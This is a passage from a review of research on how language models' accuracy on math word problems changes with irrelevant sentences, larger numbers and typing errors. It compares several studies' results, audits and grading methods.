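| Least-to-most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 99.0 | 93.4 |
| Python program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 91.0 | 74.6 |
| Step by step, no worked example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 76.0 | 64.3 |

The added sentence's topic affected accuracy most. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model solved 80.7% of the questions when the sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. Accuracy was 8.3 points lower with a familiar name than with an unfamiliar one, and 4.4 points lower with a number similar in size to those in the question than with one far out of range. With the least-to-most prompt, names and numbers changed accuracy by about a point or less, but an on-topic sentence still lowered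 it by 12.6 points compared with an off-topic one.

The model sometimes answered wrongly without using the irrelevant number. In one problem, Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs 8 × 12 / 2 = $48. The irrelevant sentence was that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With the least-to-most prompt, the model treated Maria as buying soap every 10 months and answered $960. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it did not use the 10, but it also did not divide by two, and it answered $96.

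Some of the 22.6 points lost with the chain-of-thought prompt may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the base problems rather than from distraction. They chose problems that at least one of their prompts had solved. The chain-of-thought prompt solved 95% of those, but only 60.3% of their larger GSM8K development set, so some of its successes on the base problems were probably luck that would not repeat. The comparison between topics avoids this problem because both groups of questions contain an added sentence. The 17.6-point gap between them must come from the content of the sentence.

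Shi and colleagues also counted how many base problems the model solved in every version. It solved 6% with the chain-of-thought prompt and 45% with the best method, least-to-most with a majority vote. This measure is strict because the sample has about 40 versions of each problem. A model that made random errors on only 2% of its answers would get all 40 right for 45% of the problems.

With chain of thought, the instruction raised accuracy by 5.4 points and the majority vote raised it by 15.7. The vote cut the drop from 22.6 points to 7.9. So the model could usually solve these problems, and the extra sentence made it err more often. Shi and colleagues add that for 99.7% of the questions, at least one of the 20 answers was right. That is weaker evidence of the model's ability, since a model with a one-in-four chance of being right each time would do equally well.

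### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-NoOp by adding irrelevant sentences to the templates of GSM-Symbolic. These sentences sound as if they belong to the calculation. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

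All 25 models lost accuracy. The table compares scores with and without the added clause, both on questions with new names and numbers.

| Model | No added clause (%) | Irrelevant clause (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
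| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

The paper reports a worst drop of over 65 points. That figure matches the gap between Phi-3-mini's score with the added clause and its 83.7% on the full GSM8K test, where the names and numbers also differ. Adding the clause alone lowered its accuracy by 62.7 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew their strongest conclusions from these drops. They say that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, models tend to multiply when a problem mentions a discount, whatever the context. They call this a critical flaw and count it as further support for their pattern-matching hypothesis.

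The researchers also tried to help the models by giving them better worked examples. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. In another, it contained eight GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the irrelevant clauses. The first set of examples barely changed the scores of the models they had been studying, although some weaker models did much better. With the second set, Llama-3-8B's score stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

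### When the clause changes the answer

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, and they describe no separate check that each clause was harmless. A replication posted on an online forum in 2026 tested whether that mattered. The replicators had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write an irrelevant clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, with the three examples printed in the original paper as a guide. They then removed the questions with malformed clauses, which left 945.

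Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 of the 945 clauses (12.4%), even though the prompt for writing them specified that they be unambiguous.

The replicators tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unaudited questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. On the 117 questions that passed the audit, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o is the most informative case because the replicators used the version that was current when the original paper came out.

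One clause that passed the audit was that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change the number of boys or girls on any reading. One that failed was that officials later reviewed three of Qasim's three-point baskets and ruled them two-pointers. If the problem gives him ten three-point baskets and asks how many points they were worth, the answer key has 30, but the review lowers the total to 27, so a model that answers correctly would be marked wrong.

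GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause about last month's sale price and another about how much the same bags weighed last season. The replicators argue that both prices, or both weights, might be valid. In an ordinary shop, though, last month's price doesn't apply today, and a model that uses it has made a mistake. The 828 rejected questions therefore include some whose answer really changed and some with a misleading detail that a careful reader would ignore. Removing both kinds together makes the drop disappear but doesn't show which kind caused it.

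### How much the replication can rule out

With 117 questions, a drop of a few points is hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 95% of questions without a distractor and 109 of the 117 audited ones, or 93.2%, a drop of about 2 points. The 95% Wilson interval around 93.2% runs from 87.1% to 96.5%, so the true change could be anything from a loss of 8 points to a small gain. Even if the model had solved 111 of the 117, which is no drop, a true loss of nearly 6 points would be possible. Some of the questions share a template, which widens these ranges. But even a loss of 8 points is much smaller than the 32 points GPT-4o lost on GSM-NoOp.

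In the second audit, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36% of the clauses, which leaves about 340 questions. The accuracy drops on those were also indistinguishable from zero, and with that many questions the margin of error is a little over 2 points either way.

The two auditors agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

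A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two auditors who accepted 12.4% and 36% of the clauses at random would still agree on 61% of them, mostly on rejections. If the 0.32 refers to the decision to accept or reject, the two models agreed on about 73% of the clauses, and Opus accepted roughly 100 of the 117 that GPT-5.5 accepted. With such different acceptance rates, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.40. On that reading, the low value mostly means that GPT-5.5 was stricter, and the models largely agreed on which clauses were safest.

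A more serious worry is that both auditors are language models. A clause that models wrongly use in their answers is probably also one that a model will label ambiguous. The filter may therefore keep the distractors that are easiest for models to ignore, and a small drop in accuracy on those would not be surprising. Human judges could avoid this problem by rating the clauses without seeing any model's answers. A model also wrote the clauses, and nobody outside the original team can say how closely they resemble the ones in GSM-NoOp. A similar drop on the unaudited questions suggests a resemblance but could have a different cause.

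The ambiguity explanation doesn't fit all three examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed. The replicators suggest that a solver may reasonably assume the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason, but the question was how many kiwis Oliver has, and the small ones still count. In another example, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, and the question is what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview answered $261.90, which is what the items would have cost last year.

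The models' answer to the last example is easier to defend. The question is how much more 10 loaves at $9 each cost than 10 muffins at $3 each, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer would be $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both answered $39, counting only the food left after the donation. People don't normally attach a condition to a question unless it affects the answer.

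The experiment with solved GSM-NoOp problems is also evidence against the ambiguity explanation. After seeing eight examples that ignore an extra clause, any solver should be able to infer that the questioner wants such clauses ignored. If Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 had been making a sensible guess about the questioner's intentions, the examples should have changed that guess. They didn't, so those two models probably had real difficulty with distractors. GPT-4o may not have had this difficulty, since it handled the clauses that passed the audit.

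### Distractors in Bangla

Real distraction is easier to find in smaller models and in languages with less training data. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *DAGGER*, tested both at once. They started from the Bangla versions of 250 GSM8K problems and 1,000 SVAMP problems, collections known as MGSM and MSVAMP. For each problem they made three new versions:

- one with facts about other people or places, such as how many sweets a sister has;
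- one with extra properties of the same things, such as their price or weight;
- one with events that came to nothing, such as a purchase that somebody cancelled.

The new versions contain 2.7 distractors on average, so the load is heavier than in GSM-NoOp or the replication.

| Model | MGSM, original (%) | MGSM, distractors (%) | MSVAMP, original (%) | MSVAMP, distractors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
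| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.4 | 13.7 | 53.7 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.2 | 22.2 | 54.7 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 | 54.3 | 72.3 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning model) | 82.8 | 62.9 | 78.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning model) | 88.0 | 70.5 | 81.1 | 66.9 |

The largest drop was 40.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 3B. The two reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 points. Facts about other people and places lowered accuracy the most, much as on-topic sentences and familiar names had in GSM-IC.

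Al Nazi and colleagues audited their distractors. GPT-4.1 checked whether each new version kept the original answer, and then one native speaker with mathematical training reviewed it. Of 3,750 versions, 3,685 (98%) passed, compared with 12% and 36% in the two audits of the English clauses. The Bangla distractors may well be cleaner, because the instructions for writing them were detailed. But the check was also more lenient. GPT-4.1 was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether it still held, not whether another reading was possible. When GPT-4.1 later tried to solve the approved questions itself, it got only about 65% of them right with chain of thought.

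Some of the printed questions can be read in two ways. In one, Julia plays tag with 18 children on Monday and 10 on Tuesday, and the task is to find how many more she played with on Monday. The distractor is that 15 more children came to play on Tuesday. If Julia played with them too, Tuesday's total would be 25 and the question would make no sense, so a careful reader will settle on 8 after some thought.

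Other errors can't be explained that way. In one problem, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2 and packs the rest in bags of two, which makes 14 bags. The added information is that her sister has 18 lollipops and a shop is selling 50 more. Gemma 3 12B added all of these to Jean's and answered 48. Qwen 3 8B wrote at length about whose lollipops were whose, then counted the sister's 18 as Jean's and answered 23. In another problem, a friend considers buying three dozen eggs from Lloyd but doesn't. Gemma correctly calculated Lloyd's weekly income as $294, then subtracted $6 for the eggs the friend never bought.

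Part of the loss for the reasoning models may come from a length limit. On the MGSM questions, distractors raised the average length of Qwen 3 8B's output from 2,074 tokens to 3,662, and the researchers capped it at 7,168. In one printed case, the model reached the limit before giving an answer. The researchers blame the problem's structure and the added walking times, but the model's text mostly keeps returning to a sentence in the original Bangla. In that sentence, Pancho walks 10 miles *except* at weekends, whereas the answer key is correct only if he walks 10 miles *at* weekends.

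Al Nazi and colleagues also trained models to write a solution as a graph, which lists the quantities and links each one to the calculations that use it. With this training, Gemma 3 12B lost 12.0 and 14.4 points on the two sets instead of 23.6 and 22.5. At an earlier stage of training, they tested the effect of having the model mark each quantity in the graph as a distractor or not. On the MSVAMP questions with distractors, the marks raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.4%, but they made almost no difference on the original questions. This is good evidence that some of the errors come from choosing the wrong quantities, because the marks affect that choice and not the arithmetic.

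### Distractors that are irrelevant by construction

Problems don't need an audit if they are built so that the distractor can't affect the answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GSM-DC, a test made of such problems. A program first draws a graph of quantities and picks a path through it that leads to the answer. It then adds quantities that the path doesn't depend on, though some are calculated from quantities on the path. Finally, it turns every link into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

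In the example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, so 4, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. That makes 16, but the answer is recorded as 1 because all the arithmetic is modulo 5 (only the remainder after division by 5 counts), which keeps the numbers small. The distractors, which can't change the number of Meat Markets, are the number of supermarkets on the Engineering Campus and a sum for the Arts Campus's Seafood Supermarkets.

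Yang and colleagues gave six models problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors, and scored every step as well as the answer. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen reduced the share of solutions with every step correct from 43% to 19% for xAI's Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. Each percentage is based on 100 problems, so the margin of error on each 24-point drop is about 12 points for Grok and 9 for GPT-4.1. The losses are clearly real, and ambiguity about what the questioner meant can't explain them.

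These errors may not all come from failing to recognise what is irrelevant. Fifteen extra sentences mixed in with the rest also make the problem longer and harder to keep track of, and the wording is stilted enough to slow a human reader. GPT-4.1 already failed on 74% of the five-step problems with a single distractor, so many of its failures came from something other than the number of distractors.

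Accuracy fell less on the final answers than on the steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed format for solutions, which the models learnt from five worked examples. The arithmetic may also have helped, because it was done modulo 5 and allowed only five possible answers. A model that reasoned incorrectly and ended on a random one would still be right about one time in five.

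## Wrong calculation or wrong method: what the written steps show

Several groups have graded the written steps as well as the final answer, mostly on problems with changed numbers, to tell calculation errors from method errors. Larger numbers may cause both kinds of error.

In *PAL* (2022), an early study of this question, researchers put large numbers into GSM8K problems, and accuracy with chain of thought fell from 65.6% to 20.1%. They then compared 25 pairs of solutions by hand, each pair for the same problem with and without the large numbers. The wording of the steps was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so they attributed the drop to arithmetic, but the wording did change in the other nine.

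### Recomputing a solution

Fabian is buying apples and sugar, and a pack of sugar costs a certain amount less than a kilogram of apples. Suppose he wants 37 kg of apples at $58 a kilogram and 24 packs of sugar, each $19 cheaper than a kilogram of apples. Here are a correct solution and two wrong ones:

| Step | Correct | Calculation error | Method error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of apples | 37 × 58 = 2,146 | 37 × 58 = 2,046 | 37 × 58 = 2,146 |
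| Price of one pack | 58 − 19 = 39 | 58 − 19 = 39 | 19 |
| Cost of sugar | 24 × 39 = 936 | 24 × 39 = 936 | 24 × 19 = 456 |
| Total | 3,082 | 2,982 | 2,602 |

To classify a wrong solution, the grader keeps the model's expressions but recomputes their values. In the first wrong solution, 37 × 58 + 24 × (58 − 19) comes to 3,082, the correct answer, so the model only miscalculated. In the second, 37 × 58 + 24 × 19 still comes to 2,602, so the method was wrong.

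A solution with both a calculation error and a method error counts as a method error, so the count of calculation errors leaves out some slips. "Method error" is also a broad label that covers misread sentences, missing facts and forgotten steps. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with harder mathematics, uses narrower categories. It counts 53 cases of ignoring a condition in the problem, 31 of inventing one and 27 of misinterpreting one, separately from 230 logic errors.

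### Numbers up to 9,999

Fabian's problem comes from *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga. They turned 250 GSM8K questions and their solutions into templates by hand, adding constraints such as requiring the price of the sugar to be positive. For each template, they generated 1,000 "easy" versions with numbers from 1 to 99 and 1,000 "hard" versions with numbers from 1 to 9,999.

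The researchers tested six models on these questions. They then had another model, Qwen2-Math-72B, rewrite each wrong solution with letters in place of numbers, and told it to copy any mistakes. If the final expression matched the template's, they counted the mistake as a calculation error. Otherwise, they counted it as a method error, which they call a reasoning error. The table gives both as percentages of all solutions, for four of the models and for the average of all six.

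| Model | Calculation errors: original | Easy | Hard | Method errors: original | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.2 | 7.0 | 39.9 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.2 | 13.1 | 41.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.4 | 18.5 | 49.1 | 9.6 | 16.9 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6 | 27.9 | 40.6 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 40.0 |
| Average of six | 3.3 | 17.9 | 44.8 | 9.9 | 14.1 | 19.2 |

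Three quarters of the wrong answers on the original questions were method errors, while 72% of those on the hard versions were calculation errors. Average accuracy was 50.8 points lower on the hard versions, and calculation errors account for 41.5 of those points.

The original questions come from the public training set of GSM8K, so the models may have memorised some of them. Comparing the easy and hard versions mostly avoids that problem. Accuracy was 32 points lower on the hard versions, and method errors accounted for about 5 of those points. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga conclude that arithmetic is the main weakness, but that larger numbers also harm the reasoning steps.

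### Numbers up to ten million

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used much larger numbers in their GSM-Ranges test. They chose 100 GSM8K questions without fractions or division and replaced the numbers at six levels. Level 1 keeps the number of digits in each original number. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each further level multiplies the range by ten, so level 6 runs from one million to ten million. When the answer is a product, they enlarged only one factor to keep the result manageable.

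The researchers gave nine models 5,000 questions at each level. For each wrong answer, GPT-4o translated the written solution into a Python program that followed the same steps. If running the program produced the right answer, the model had miscalculated or miscopied a number. Otherwise, it had made a method error, which the researchers call a logical error.

| Model | Method errors (%): original | Level 1 | Level 6 | Calculation or copying errors (%): level 1 | Level 6 |
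|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| WizardMath 7B | 7 | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |

Method errors increased from level 1 to level 6 in every model except GPT-4o, whose rate rose to 6.9% at levels 2 and 3 and then came back down. Averaged over all nine models, accuracy fell by 38 points, of which method errors account for 6.6, or 17%. In the other study, by a different group using different questions and graders, method errors made up 18% of the loss between the original and hard questions.

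Gemma 2 2B's rate of method errors was also 6 points higher at level 1 than on the original questions, although the numbers had as many digits in both. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of the originals. However, there are only 100 original questions, so the gap could be due to chance. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini did slightly better at level 1 than on the originals.

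### How a larger number could change the method

The method for solving a problem doesn't depend on how large its numbers are, so the rise in method errors is surprising. Some of the printed errors are clearly method errors. In one problem, Finn can see 9,360,266 tadpoles, another 7,180,820 come out of hiding, and then 12,947,038 hide under a rock. A model added the last group instead of subtracting it. In another, Laurel gets 8,852,986 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a baby shower, and 5,309,889 from her mother. The model left the friend's outfits out of the total.

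Shrestha and colleagues suggest that large numbers are rare in models' training data. About 95% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000. Method errors generally rose more between levels 1 and 3 than between levels 3 and 6, which would make sense if all numbers above a certain size were about equally unfamiliar.

Large numbers can also change how a model interprets a sentence. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga give a problem about a laundromat where "it costs $50 for a washer" and Samantha washes 23 loads. Llama-3.1-70B correctly treated the $50 as the price of each load. In a hard version, where the washer costs $5,274, it treated the price as a single payment. The model made method errors on 48 of the 1,000 easy versions of this problem and 855 of the hard ones.

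The researchers attribute the change to the extra digits, which give the model more tokens to read. But $5,274 is an absurd price for one load of washing and a plausible one for a machine, so a person might also wonder which was meant. In the answer key, the price applies to every load, so part of this "method error" may be a sensible response to a strange question. The researchers accept unrealistic numbers because they think a solver should follow the stated conditions rather than common sense, but here the conditions are unclear. If about 19 of the 250 templates were like this one, they would account for the whole increase in the model's method errors between the original and hard questions.

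A calculation slip can also lead to a wrong method. If a model added up Finn's tadpoles and got 6,541,086 instead of 16,541,086, its total would be smaller than the number that hid, and it might reverse the subtraction to avoid a negative answer. Recomputing that solution would give another wrong answer, so the grader would record a method error. Large numbers cause more slips, so they may also cause more of these method errors.

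Models still seem able to use the correct method when the numbers are large. Shrestha and colleagues had four models answer 100 questions repeatedly, with random sampling. On its first try, Gemma 2 2B used a correct method for 74 questions at level 1 and 59 at level 6. Within eight tries, it used one at least once for 89 questions at level 1 and 84 at level 6, and within 48 tries, for 92 and 94. With 48 tries, though, a model with only a 5% chance of finding the right method on each try would still find it at least once on 91% of questions. The larger numbers made the wrong method more common, so the model does worse in ordinary use, where it answers once.

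Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested setting up a calculation separately from carrying it out. If Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, the model has to write only the expression 12 × (50/60) in one task and calculate only its value in another. In a third version, she earns $*x* an hour and works for *y* minutes, so there is nothing to calculate. Across four Llama and Qwen models, chain of thought improved accuracy by 58.7 points on the calculation task, but by only 6.7 points on the version with letters.

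Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy losses on changed problems may come mainly from arithmetic. But their main results concern models that answer without writing any steps, which makes arithmetic especially hard. In GSM-Ranges, the models wrote their steps, and some still chose the wrong method more often as the numbers got larger. Długosz and colleagues found that phi-2's accuracy recovered when it wrote programs, but they cite GSM-Ranges to caution that having a computer do the arithmetic may not always be enough.

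### The same sums without the story

Shrestha and colleagues also tested whether models calculate worse inside a story. They collected the sums that models had got wrong at levels 1 and 2 and asked the same models for each sum on its own. At level 2, the models seem to have failed again on only 1,092 of 5,543 sums, or 20%. The researchers conclude that a story makes arithmetic harder, perhaps because models mostly learn sums in isolation. The printed table doesn't state whether its counts are right or wrong answers, but wrong answers better fit this conclusion and the high accuracy of such models on small sums.

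The test can't establish that, because it includes only sums that the models had already got wrong. A model that makes occasional slips will get most of those sums right on another attempt, whether or not they are part of a story. The researchers would also need to test the sums that the models got right in the stories, and count how many they now got wrong.

Stronger models made few errors of either kind. Shrestha and colleagues gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 100 questions at each level. It made 4 to 6 method errors and at most 2 calculation errors per level, and its average output grew from 288 tokens at level 1 to 580 at level 6. But *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that all the models it tested, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did poorly on plain addition once the numbers were long enough. Most of their errors were digits lined up in the wrong columns or mistakes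 in borderline carries, where two digits add up to 9 or 10.

### Models that fail on different changes

Equal accuracy drops can also come from different kinds of change. Golsefid tested rewordings, typing errors, new layouts, distractors, harmless padding and conflicting instructions, each at five levels of severity. A seventh kind of change made the question unanswerable, so the right response was to object. Her results show which changes cause failures, but they don't separate calculation errors from method errors because she did not grade the steps.

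A language model wrote the changed questions, and automatic checks then filtered them. One check confirmed that the numbers were intact. For four kinds of change, including rewordings and distractors, another model judged whether the new text still implied the original. Other model judges checked that added material was irrelevant, or that questions meant to be unanswerable had no answer. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. Golsefid left comparing the model judges with human judges to future work.

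For most kinds of change, she set the severity level by measuring how much of the text had changed, because the generator didn't always deliver the severity she requested. The measure is

changed share = 1 − 2*M* / *T*,

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. For each kind of change, a model's collapse point is the lowest level at which it loses more than a fifth of its original accuracy.

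Accuracy fell by 48 points for both models between the unchanged questions and level 5, from 94% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 89% to 41% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 1 with distractors and at level 3 with padding, while Gemini did not collapse at any level with either. With conflicting instructions, such as a fake command from an administrator, GPT-4o-mini collapsed at level 2 and Gemini only at level 5.

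Much of the shared 48-point loss comes instead from unanswerable questions. At level 5, these questions have an impossible premise, and both models objected to only 7% or 8% of them, usually working out a number anyway. The models had been told to explain when a question could not be answered, and they objected to over 90% of the questions that lacked necessary information.

GPT-4o-mini's trouble with distractors may come partly from the prompt. According to the paper's main text, the model wrote out its steps, but the prompt printed in the appendix allows only a final answer. If GPT-4o-mini followed that prompt, it had to solve the problems without writing any steps, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it replies without showing its steps. Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model whose prompt asked for written steps, scored about the same with distractors (73%) as on unchanged questions (72%),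 while GPT-4o-mini dropped from 89% to 68%. The scores with distractors give more weight to questions with larger changes. The two models fail differently, but the test doesn't show that this is because one reasons better than the other.

### Mistakes in the grading

Step-level grading requires a grader that copies flawed solutions faithfully, but language models tend to repair them. Shrestha and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often corrected faulty logic when it could see the full problem, so they gave it only a list of the numbers. They then classified 200 answers by hand and agreed with the automatic label on 197. Given the sample size, the true rate of labeling errors could be as high as 4.3%. If every such error turned a calculation error into a method error, mislabeling would explain only about 3 points of Gemma 2 2B's 14-point rise, but it could explain most of Llama 3.2 3B's 5-point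 rise.

Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga showed their grader the full question. They checked 300 wrong solutions and found that the grader had correctly copied 96% of those with calculation errors but only 79% of those with method errors. If the grader repaired a method error while copying, it would look like a calculation error, so they may have undercounted method errors. Even if every failed copy led to the wrong label, the true share of method errors on the hard versions would be only about 22% instead of 19%.

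People also disagree about where a solution goes wrong. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the first wrong step in solutions written by models. The first three experts agreed on only 66.7% of the faulty GSM8K solutions in the final set. The researchers brought in up to two more experts to settle disagreements. They discarded about 30% of solutions across all four sources.

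They asked only for the first error because it is unclear how to judge the steps that follow. If a model works out *x* = 2 when *x* is 3, and then does valid algebra with the 2, the later steps could be marked right or wrong. Yang, Huang and colleagues, who built GSM-DC, labelled every step after the first error as wrong when they trained a grader. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) gives its grader the opposite rule, that valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result is not an error. One early slip could therefore count as five faulty steps under the first rule and only one under the second. Recomputing the whole solution avoids this problem because the corrected value carries through to the later steps.

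Both studies of larger numbers graded only the solutions with wrong answers, so they missed any faulty method that reached the right answer. Such cases are probably rare in school arithmetic, since Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in only 7 of 200 GSM8K solutions with correct answers (3.5%). On harder material, strict step checking can overcount faulty methods. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science problems, a step checker found local slips in 53% of solutions that had reached the right answer by a legitimate method.

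Even perfect grading would cover only what the model wrote. A model can write down 24 × 39 and get 936 from memory, or reach an answer before it writes the steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that how much the answer depends on the written steps varies with task difficulty.

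## Typing errors: arithmetic compared with knowledge questions

Larger numbers make a calculation harder, but typing errors that leave the numbers unchanged don't. Researchers can also add typing errors to any kind of question and so compare tasks. If the same errors reduce a model's accuracy more on word problems than on factual questions, they may be damaging its reasoning rather than its access to knowledge. Three groups have published relevant results. Accuracy often falls most on arithmetic in raw percentage points, but usually not after a correction for lucky guesses.

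### Errors chosen to do harm

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for the typing errors that would most hurt a model's performance. The errors could be a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. Their program measured which words in the question most affected the chance that the model would reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It then made several versions of the question, each with one random error in one of those words, and kept the version that made this reply most likely. It repeated the process from that version to add more errors, up to eight.

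They ran the search on all the GSM8K test questions and on samples from two other sets, BBH (difficult logic and language tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). The table shows the published scores, in per cent, averaged over four models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B).

| Rounds of editing | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 39.4 | 44.3 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 36.1 | 41.2 |
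| 2 | 25.3 | 33.3 | 39.8 |
| 4 | 19.7 | 29.9 | 37.2 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 26.4 | 33.7 |

A single typing error lowered the models' accuracy by between 3 and 4 points on every benchmark. With eight errors, accuracy fell by 17 points on GSM8K, 13 on BBH and 11 on MMLU.

Most of this loss comes from using a search to choose the errors. Four chosen errors lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K from 43.7% to 27.1%, but four random ones lowered it only to 39.2%. Gemma-7B did slightly better with random errors than with none. The search targeted refusals rather than bad reasoning, so some of the lost answers may be refusals. But some errors changed how a model understood the problem. In one example, "year" became "yar" and "has" became "haas", and the model mixed up the novels Regina wrote this year with those she wrote last year.

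The comparison between the three sets is uneven because they differ in worked examples and question length. The models saw no worked examples before a GSM8K question, but they saw three before a BBH question and five before an MMLU question, all free of typing errors. This gave them more help on BBH and MMLU. However, eight errors affect a much larger share of a short question than of a long one, and one MMLU question has only twelve words, including its four options.

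Gan and colleagues also gave the questions they had edited for Mistral-7B to larger models. With eight errors, GPT-3.5 lost 14 points on GSM8K, 10 on BBH and 11 on MMLU, while GPT-4 lost 7, 4 and 4. Gan and colleagues concluded that typing errors hardly matter to a model that understands text about as well as people do. They used only 100 questions from each set for these two models, too few to tell whether GPT-4 really lost more on arithmetic.

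### Errors that people make

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tried to imitate ordinary typing errors. Their program, MulTypo, uses the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It alters long words more often than short ones and never alters the first letter of a word. People judged an average of 10 out of 15 of its English sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout.

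MulTypo also skips digits and number words such as "three", which keeps the quantities in a word problem intact. The researchers accept that this makes the errors a little less realistic.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on text with typing errors equal to 10%, 40% and 70% of the number of words. On MGSM, a set of translated GSM8K problems, the Qwen models' accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest error rate. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, even the OLMo models, which were trained mainly on English text, lost less than 10 points. The researchers concluded that typing errors disrupt multi-step reasoning more than tasks that only require sorting text into categories.

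### Four tests with the same error rate

The most direct comparison comes from Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They altered 10% of the words in four kinds of question, changing each word either by replacing one letter with a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. Besides GSM8K, they used these tests:

- BoolQ, which asks a yes-or-no question about a passage that comes with it;
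- PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to do an everyday physical task;
- HellaSwag, which asks which of four endings best continues a description.

The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each test and ran the experiment three times, with different samples and typing errors each time. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points.

| Model | Error | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
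|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Swapped letters | 4.9 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Swapped letters | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Swapped letters | 8.9 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Swapped letters | 6.6 | 17.1 | 15.5 | 27.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Mistyped keys | 6.6 | 17.0 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mistyped keys | 11.1 | 17.2 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
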